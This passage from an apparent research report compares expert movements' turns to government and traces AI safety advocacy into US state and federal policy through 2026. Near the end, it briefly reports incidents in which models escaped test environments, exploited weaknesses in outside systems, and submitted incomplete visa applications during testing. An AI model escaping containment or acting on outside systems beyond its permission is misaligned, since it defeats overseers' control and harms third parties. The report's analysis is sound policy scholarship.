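In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert this recombinant DNA into bacteria. Some of them worried that the altered bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including any that would insert genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds most biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines.

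About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk. These included physical precautions, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH worked these ideas into detailed guidelines and issued them in June 1976. No agency could compel companies to follow them, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for members of Congress, notes that most companies chose to comply and that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines.

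The biologists had little trouble gaining access to government. The NIH already paid for their research, and they knew more about the risks than anyone else the NIH could have asked. Of the four cases, this one fits Haas's theory most closely.

The scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers printed frightening headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop the research at Harvard, warning that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to pause the riskier work while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977, Time reported, the city council allowed the research to resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

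Members of Congress introduced at least 12 bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account, says scientists could have been fined up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

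Many of the biologists who had accepted the guidelines now lobbied against a law. In 1977 more than 100 scientists at a research conference signed an open letter to Congress opposing strict legislation, and the American Society for Microbiology coordinated opposition among scientific societies.

Universities had a narrower aim. Harvard wanted a federal law that would override stricter local rules, while environmental groups wanted towns to keep their powers. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* reported that Harvard and other universities had formed a group, Friends of DNA, to share news about the bills, and that a congressional aide called the House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". The Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that in 1978 the chairman of a House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. Congressional staff said the draft contained procedural errors,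 and another congressman produced an alternative that restored the federal override.

None of the bills became law. The lobbying probably contributed, but Congress was also divided over whether to trust scientists, regulate them or leave the matter to local governments. Kennedy, for instance, strongly supported local control, which put his bill at odds with the House's. New evidence also suggested the danger was smaller than feared. In September 1977 Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, citing research by one of the scientists who had signed Berg's letter.

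*The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper by the congressional staff member Zimmerman, describes a modest compromise bill that would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to everyone for two years. Even that bill failed. Zimmerman complained that some scientists had assumed any federal involvement would mean repression. Without a federal law, Harvard didn't get its override, and Cambridge kept its ordinance.

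In December 1978 the government relaxed the guidelines, as the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. By then the biologists had delayed some experiments for years and had to accept more members of the public on the NIH's advisory committee. They had also lost some trust. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade, and Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* pointed out that Stanford and the University of California had applied for patents in the field they wanted scientists to regulate.

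Abbott's account of professions helps explain what the biologists wanted. They accepted burdensome rules from an agency that relied on their advice, but fought a commission that might not have relied on it. They were defending their jurisdiction over the risk as well as their freedom to experiment.

### Molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, proposed molecule-sized machines that would build products by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he predicted cheap manufacturing and the repair of human cells, but warned that machines able to copy themselves could do enormous damage. That year he helped found the Foresight Institute in California to prepare society for the technology. The encyclopedia entry *Kim Eric Drexler* lists the institute's later sister organisations, including one that did research and another,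 the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology, that worked on public policy.

On 26 June 1992 Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who became vice president seven months later. Regis's *It's a small, small world* describes Drexler arriving alone and at his own expense, with 50 copies of a nine-page statement in a cardboard box. He needed only one interested senator in order to testify, not a large following or the support of other scientists.

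The government eventually created a large nanotechnology programme, but not the one Drexler wanted. On 20 May 1999, the American Institute of Physics reported, the White House named nanotechnology as one of 11 research priorities for its next budget. A month later, a House subcommittee held hearings with witnesses including Ralph Merkle, an ally of Drexler's, and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. The Foresight Institute's *Historical interest transcript of 1999 US House hearing* calls the hearings important in strengthening support for the programme, which the Clinton administration was still considering.

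President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and asked Congress for nearly $500 million for its first year. The initiative defined nanotechnology broadly enough to include much existing research in chemistry, materials science and electronics. This gave thousands of established scientists a reason to support it, though most of them had no interest in Drexler's machines.

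Drexler's supporters soon noticed his absence. In the mailing-list post *Re: Clinton's National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked how anyone could write 101 pages on the subject without mentioning Drexler, Merkle or Foresight. Yudkowsky, who helped found what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that same year, wondered whether officials were deliberately shutting Foresight out, were avoiding a name that would put readers off, or were simply uninformed. Another list member replied, suggesting that Drexler was left out because scientists get credit through citations and his work had little direct connection with current research.

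Over the next few years there was more reason to suspect deliberate exclusion. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay that drew on Drexler's warnings and proposed giving up some lines of research. Drexler's ideas were now a liability for officials trying to raise money. In 2001 Smalley attacked the science, arguing that a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to work in such a small space and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that living cells already contain molecular machines. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

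Money was also at stake. In *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin!*, a partisan account, Hughes said that Drexler had the moral and scientific high ground while his critics at the Initiative controlled the funding. It's hard to separate financial motives from scientific ones, because officials who sincerely thought Drexler was wrong would also have refused him money.

By 2002 nanotechnology had a trade association, and its director testified at a U.S. Senate hearing along with a White House official and the head of an expert review of the Initiative. Drexler kept trying to redirect the programme. In *Dear Mr. President*, he argued that molecular machine systems must be a central priority, and told policy makers that they "need not defer to the judgment of narrow technical experts". This was a strange position for an expert movement, but by then most of the recognised experts disagreed with him.

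The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 189, 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) records a hearing that May on the Initiative's progress and on moving research out of universities and government laboratories. In December, President Bush signed the act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier House version had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final text substituted "molecular self-assembly", a process that chemists already used. The resulting 2006 report still considered Drexler's ideas, found that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems could do, and recommended funding research that could lead to experimental demonstrations.

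Drexler and Foresight helped make "nanotechnology" a word that politicians knew, then lost control of its meaning. The Initiative's planners were far better than Drexler at what Frickel and Gross call framing, largely because they left out molecular manufacturing, the part he cared about.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation

The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, the writer John Perry Barlow and the programmer John Gilmore founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in 1990, after federal agents hunting for hackers raided people the founders considered innocent. One of its first projects was a lawsuit, won in 1993, against the Secret Service for seizing computers from a small games publisher. The EFF dealt with the state from the beginning, but it shifted from the courts to Congress. It opened a Washington office in 1992 under Jerry Berman, a former lobbyist for the American Civil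 Liberties Union (ACLU), and later moved its headquarters there from Cambridge.

Digital telephone networks threatened to make wiretapping harder, so from 1992 the FBI proposed laws that would force companies to build wiretapping capability into their systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) coordinated a coalition against these proposals. In testimony to Congress on 3 May 1994, the EFF said the coalition had more than 50 members, including computer and communications companies and public-interest groups (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1994). The EFF's *EFFector Online* (1994) reported that the coalition had already written to the White House and the FBI's director that spring.

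Then two legislators known for defending civil liberties, Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, decided to write a narrower bill. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, they asked for its help, and Berman said months of work had produced a proposal significantly better than the FBI's. The EFF's technical knowledge was useful to Leahy and Edwards, and so was its coalition, because a bill that telephone companies could accept was more likely to pass.

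Clinton signed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. It gave the FBI the main thing it wanted by requiring telephone companies to make their networks accessible for lawful wiretaps, and it authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes. It also made real gains for privacy by exempting online information services and making it harder for the police to get records of who had e-mailed whom.

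The EFF and its allies disagreed about the deal. *The Digital Telephony Act (CALEA)*, a university course page, says that the new privacy protections led the EFF to support the revised bill, while the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed it. The critics could point out that the FBI had failed for two years to get what it wanted. The *EFF Statement on Leahy/Edwards Digital Telephony Bill* (1994) credited the EFF with stopping the earlier proposals. Berman's side could reply that with Leahy and Edwards behind a bill, some law was likely to pass with or without the EFF. Nobody can know whether refusing to negotiate would have stopped the law or made it worse.

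The organisation split within two months. Meeks (1994) reported in *Changes in the Wind At EFF* that the EFF had fired Berman and planned to return to its grassroots origins. Berman called the firing "baloney" and suggested that he might have wanted to leave. Simson Garfinkel wrote in the *Boston Globe* that three top officials had resigned and members were arguing over whether the EFF had become too close to telecommunications and computer companies. Berman started the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, and the EFF moved to San Francisco in 1995.

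Each organisation kept part of the original strategy. The new centre stayed close to Congress, and eWeek's *Bridge to the Hill* later described it as a Washington powerhouse. The EFF went back to the courts, where it supported Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software without a government licence. It had left the capital, but it was still trying to change what the government did through the courts, which are part of the state. One of its gains from 1994 was lost in 2005, when federal regulators extended CALEA to broadband internet providers and some internet telephone services. A court upheld the decision the next year.

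### Comparing the four cases

The table compares the cases on motives and conditions from earlier parts of the report.

| | Atomic scientists | Recombinant DNA | Molecular nanotechnology | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relied on others' numbers or contacts** | Yes: unions, farmers, women's groups | Partly: universities and scientific societies | Yes, but found few lasting allies | Yes: companies and advocacy groups |
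| **Needed to bind people who refused** | Yes, for world control | Partly: the guidelines couldn't compel companies | Hardly: it wanted research funding | No: it wanted to restrain the FBI |
| **Wanted control of its own work** | Strongly | Strongly | Weakly | No |
| **Role of patrons** | Minor | Universities lobbied for their own researchers | Public money strengthened rivals | Critics blamed corporate ties |
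| **Official uncertainty** | High | High | High, but officials preferred other experts | Moderate |
| **Ally in office** | McMahon | Fredrickson | Gore, for the first hearing | Leahy and Edwards |
| **Timing** | Early, until the spy scare | Early at the NIH, late in Congress | Early hearing, but others designed the programme | While legislators were writing the bill |
| **Unity** | Advisers and younger scientists disagreed | Most leading biologists agreed, with vocal critics | Prominent scientists rejected the core idea | Allies split over the deal |

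In three of the cases, officials acted first. The physicists organised against a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted, the biologists lobbied Congress after Kennedy had proposed a commission, and the EFF built its coalition against the FBI's plans. The five motives discussed earlier mostly involve experts wanting the state to do something new, whereas these experts mainly wanted to stop or limit what it did. A movement that wants nothing new from government may therefore still turn to the state because officials have plans that affect it.

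An outside threat can draw experts into political work, and other motives can keep them there after the threat has passed. The atomic scientists kept campaigning for world control of atomic energy after they had defeated the May-Johnson bill, and the EFF found new cases to fight. The biologists, however, largely stopped once the threat to them had passed.

Gouldner's class theory fits this case poorly, because it suggests that experts would welcome a new commission that needed scientific staff, and the biologists fought one. The theory fits nanotechnology better, since researchers in many fields gained from a new public programme, but an ordinary wish for grants explains that case just as well.

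Every group had an ally in office, so having one doesn't explain why some groups did better than others. Gore's interest got Drexler a hearing in 1992, but when officials spent money, they turned to scientists with more standing in established fields. Officials could also choose between rival experts in the earlier debate that led to the ABM Treaty. Disagreement alone didn't keep a group out, since the physicists and the civil liberties groups were divided too. Drexler lost out because his critics were better placed to judge grant applications.

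The experts had the most control over a policy at first and often lost it later. A committee added a secrecy clause to McMahon's bill, the nanotechnology act lost its study of molecular manufacturing, and regulators extended CALEA after the people who had negotiated its exemptions moved on. The biologists kept more control, probably because the agency that wrote their rules also administered them and kept asking for their advice.

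### Limits of the comparison

All four groups left good records because they reached Congress or the newspapers. A group that wrote to a few officials, got no reply and gave up would leave much less for historians to find. Many such failures could have gone unrecorded, so these four cases can't show how often turning to the state succeeds. They also can't show how common it is, because there is no count of the expert movements that never did so.

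The groups were also all American. Congress has many committees, and an ambitious senator can hold a hearing or write a bill without the president's permission. A Swedish or French movement might have found no equivalent of McMahon, but it might have dealt with a ministry better able to carry out what it promised.

Much of the evidence comes from interested parties. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* says the Federation was instrumental in passing the McMahon Act but says less about the act's secrecy provisions. The EFF's account of its influence on CALEA comes from the people who negotiated the law, and Foresight had reason to emphasise the hearing where its ally spoke.

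With so few cases, rival explanations can fit equally well. Drexler's was the only group whose central idea leading scientists rejected, and that may be why it got so little. But it was also the only one that mainly wanted government funding. The others were trying to block or soften official plans, which may be easier. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a group that had little support in its own field and went to Washington only to stop a bill.

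## How did AI safety communities move from technical work to government?

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), the founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

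In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe more than a decade of mailing-list discussions between Bostrom and members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which contributed to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most people at the two institutes had no background in technical AI research, and a small group of private donors paid for the early work. From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI focused on building communities, including one on LessWrong, a blog about reasoning well. Anyone willing to learn the vocabulary could join, but the arguments and the money stayed within a small group.

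The community's first powerful contacts were in business. Yudkowsky introduced Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, to the founders of DeepMind, a start-up that aimed to build AI more capable than people. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. A group that feared advanced AI had therefore helped finance a company trying to build it, years before the group had much to do with any government.

Some members were already thinking about what makes a movement succeed. In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Frickel, who told him that many scientists wrongly believe the best new ideas win, when the ideas that win usually have champions who build networks and alliances. Muehlhauser later ran grants for AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder. There is no evidence that the interview influenced those grants, but at least one person directing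 money toward policy had considered how movements succeed well before the public was interested in AI.

### Donors pay for policy centres and fellowships

Much larger donations arrived in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and joined other donors in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI, then also a non-profit. Campos and Schiff see this as the start of a shift in power from MIRI to people associated with effective altruism. The newcomers were less pessimistic about alignment than MIRI was, and they expected AI to improve gradually. Gradual progress would leave time to study each generation of systems and learn how to govern them, which gave people more reason to work on policy.

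Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and, according to Campos and Schiff, had granted the field $330 million by 2023. Much of this went to technical research, conferences and training. The community is still divided over one grant, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics say it helped OpenAI accelerate AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's approach to safety.

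Other grants went directly to policy research. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, left for the Biden White House and then became head of RAND. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity.

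Fellowships placed people inside government. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for the first group of technology policy fellows, who could work in the executive branch, in Congress or at a think tank. It expected most of them to have no policy experience. A new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the programme that year. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes placements of one or two years, mostly for people with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

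*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation, found that by October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who worked most closely on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of such fellows. Supporters and critics of the network in the Politico article agreed that it had grown partly because Washington had very few staff who understood AI.

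Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends Horizon to donors, claims that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This would be good evidence of a lasting shift, but people who apply for a policy fellowship may have planned to stay anyway.

By the measures suggested earlier, the AI safety community's turn to the state began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Money and staff had started to move, but the turn was still partial. Campos and Schiff say that the community focused mainly on technical research until the release and then moved a large part of its attention to policy.

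### The 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. In early May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

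No company paused. Frazier (2024) concluded in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the March letter attracted headlines but did nothing to slow AI's momentum. This is correct about the companies, but the letters seem to have had more effect on politicians. In May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and in November he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems.

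Britain also created an AI Safety Institute out of a task force it had given £100 million earlier in the year. Politico reported that researchers linked to effective altruism and focused on long-term risks largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the institute with hiring technical experts from leading companies to test models and with inspiring similar bodies in other countries. As Haas would have predicted, experts who had helped define a problem then took government posts to work on it.

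In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The British institute survived a change of government, though it is now called the AI Security Institute. It may have survived partly because it had a budget, a staff and a job to do, whereas the American reporting rule depended on a single order that the next president could cancel.

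### MIRI puts policy ahead of research

MIRI is the clearest case of a technical group that turned to the state, because its leaders published their reasons at the time. It worked mainly on mathematical theory from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy approach to alignment from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the second effort had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and changed its priorities in 2023. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the decision in January 2024.

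Bourgon said MIRI's leaders turned to policy because they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope of persuading governments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, which made dangerous systems seem closer. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a private Senate forum, which Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to cause doomsday.

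MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Research would continue, but policy and communications would probably come first. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) added that a halt would have to last "a very long time".

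Someone at MIRI attached a dissent to Bourgon's statement, arguing that MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term was research, and that government advisers, regulators and company decision-makers needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. A commenter feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical work. These objections are serious, because failing to solve alignment doesn't make researchers good at politics, and MIRI had a communications team of two at the start of 2024.

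In a communications strategy published in May 2024, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience but refused to bargain with them, because it expected compromise to make any law useless. It said that many other organisations were already taking a pragmatic approach, and that some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI while saying something milder in public. MIRI also chose not to invest in protests, because they didn't suit its strengths.

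MIRI therefore turned to the state without fully adopting an inside or outside strategy. It hoped that officials would act once they understood the danger, much as a scientist hopes colleagues will accept a proof. The weakness of this strategy is that an official may understand the argument and still want to know what other countries will do before acting.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The wider community faced its first major test in California's legislature. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut down their models and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed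 the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people were using them for anything risky. He also asked a group of academics to advise on a better approach. Their report emphasised transparency, as did Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

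SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to undergo outside audits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill and that its supporters gave up safety and liability provisions to get it passed.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the maximums are now $1 million and $3 million. Illinois then passed SB 315, which requires the outside audits that California had left out.

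| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state, publish safety frameworks and reports on models, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Every year from 2028 |

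The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York details and compares the three laws. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary, gives the date of the first Illinois audits. New York has also created an office to oversee the companies and a university centre to evaluate advanced systems independently, so some of the expertise will be outside the companies.

The three laws mostly require companies to write down their precautions, follow them and report when something goes wrong. None requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. The laws require less than SB 1047 would have, and much less than the halt MIRI proposed.

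### The White House accord and what followed

The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable AI models, called frontier models, before release. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access, have an internal team check the controls, and accept outside auditors and further oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

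The companies have since set a timetable for the accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from early December, says they promised to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee will judge whether companies are keeping to the accord.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. Clayton wants companies to report incidents quickly and is considering making this mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

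California went further in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a state agency's recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would still have to act on these recommendations.

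Congress had passed no comparable law by the start of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI safety caucus. Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

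### Did the movement serve its donors or the companies?

Critics of the fellowships said that a private funder had bought influence over public policy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy also had close ties to the companies that Congress was considering regulating. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

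Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it was misguided to think that money motivated its staff or donors, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. The senators' offices said they made their own decisions. Other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

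These replies address the charge of greed better than the concern about disclosure, since even people who are completely sincere about a danger should tell the public who pays them. Horizon wouldn't tell Politico how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

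Critics also charged that safety rules would protect the largest developers from competition. In 2023 some senators proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, and a RAND researcher circulated a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for licences, which made her suspicion reasonable. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it looked "like picking winners".

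Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. The laws passed so far support his view more than Raji's. None requires a licence, and New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Critics can still point out that large companies lobbied against stricter laws and got ones they could accept.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that Congress would pay attention to AI only briefly and would waste the chance on speculative dangers while existing systems spread bias and misinformation. State governments have not had to choose between speculative and existing harms. New York regulates companion chatbots and has passed a law to protect children from manipulative chatbots, and California has laws on deepfakes, privacy and workers. Venkatasubramanian's prediction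 about Congress is harder to judge, because Congress has not passed a broad law on either kind of harm.

Campos and Schiff suggest that friendships between safety advocates and AI executives may discourage funders from supporting anything too hostile to the industry. They compare these friendships to environmentalists being close friends with oil executives. The same ties helped the community get chief executives to sign the 2023 statement. MIRI did demand a worldwide shutdown, which no large developer wanted, but it was an outlier.

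### What would have happened without the advocates?

Donors and advocates were mostly responsible for the policy centres and fellowships. Donors funded CSET three years before ChatGPT, when few politicians were asking for advice about catastrophic AI risk. Without Open Philanthropy, Washington would probably still have had some AI experts, but fewer who worried about extinction.

ChatGPT mostly explains the timing of what came next. Bourgon said that its release had made policymakers more willing to discuss the subject. But politicians could have spent 2023 on cheating in schools, jobs and biased software rather than human extinction, and researchers in AI ethics had already persuaded many governments to include such concerns in their strategies. The safety community's arguments and famous signatories probably account for much of the attention that extinction received. AI companies helped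 too, as their leaders could talk about the power of their products and sound responsible at the same time.

Company interests better explain why the laws are weak than why they exist. The largest developers fought SB 1047, which they would not have done if they had simply wanted regulation to protect them. Once some law looked likely, they had good reason to prefer one that required disclosure over one that increased their liability. Politicians had their own reasons for moderation. Newsom, for example, did not want to damage an important industry in his state.

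The incidents of 2026 cannot have caused SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because governors had already signed both. They had much more to do with the later measures. California's announcement cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Clayton defended mandatory reporting by pointing to Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Governments would want to know about such incidents even if there had never been an AI safety movement.

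The movement's influence is easier to see in what officials proposed after the incidents. SB 1047 included independent audits and the ability to shut down a model. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but his administration recommended both measures in 2026. This looks like the pattern Kingdon described, in which an event gives politicians a reason to take up a proposal that specialists have already prepared. The advocates did not create the opportunity, and without the incidents officials might have taken much longer to take up their ideas. But officials with only the incidents to go on might have stopped at better reporting and computer security, because a limit on AI systems that design their successors is a less obvious response to a hacked website.

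The accord is the hardest to attribute. Safety advocates have long demanded outside audits, but voluntary audits also suit companies that hope to avoid a law. The incidents and the companies' interests might have been enough to produce the accord.

### Testing the five motives

The idea that persuasion does not bind developers best fits the community's demands. The signatories of the March 2023 letter asked companies to pause voluntarily and wanted governments to step in if they refused. MIRI's proposed halt could hardly work without government enforcement, because a single developer that carried on would defeat it. Anthropic, which already published a safety policy, endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, which is consistent with the hypothetical example of four developers. However, donors funded CSET in 2019, before any such appeal to the companies had failed, so this motive can't explain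 the whole turn toward government.

Patronage is a better explanation for those early years, because the policy centres and fellowships existed only because one foundation chose to pay for them. Patronage explains MIRI's change of direction poorly, because MIRI changed its strategy before it had to ask donors for more money. In May 2024 it said it was about to raise funds for the first time in five years. By December, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), it had enough money for about two years and was unsure where further funding would come from. If MIRI's policy work outlasts a loss of funding, that will be further evidence against patronage as its motive.

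The community's small size better explains why it worked through intermediaries than why it chose government. It relied on chief executives, prize-winning scientists and sympathetic legislators to reach people it could not reach alone. It had also used intermediaries with companies, as when Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

For most of this history, AI safety researchers did not seek legal recognition as a profession, but that may be changing. Newsom recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. The Illinois audits will create more work of this kind. Some safety researchers may end up doing this work, but nobody has shown that they wanted the laws for that reason. The researchers' main opponents have been companies and investors, not neighbouring professions.

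The class-power explanation has the least support. A worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work would put many highly educated people out of work. California's proposed power to cap self-improving systems would give experts in government wide discretion, but it responds to a specific danger, and its supporters haven't generally asked for more official control over other fields.

The first reason MIRI gave was that its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, which none of the five motives covers. The campaigners who created the Forest Stewardship Council had moved in the opposite direction, from governments that disappointed them to companies. MIRI's leaders turned to government because it seemed slightly less hopeless than the alternatives, not because they thought it was a promising route to safe AI. A group that thinks this way may turn to government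 even when its chances there are poor.

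## Why do parts of the AI safety community stay within technical networks?

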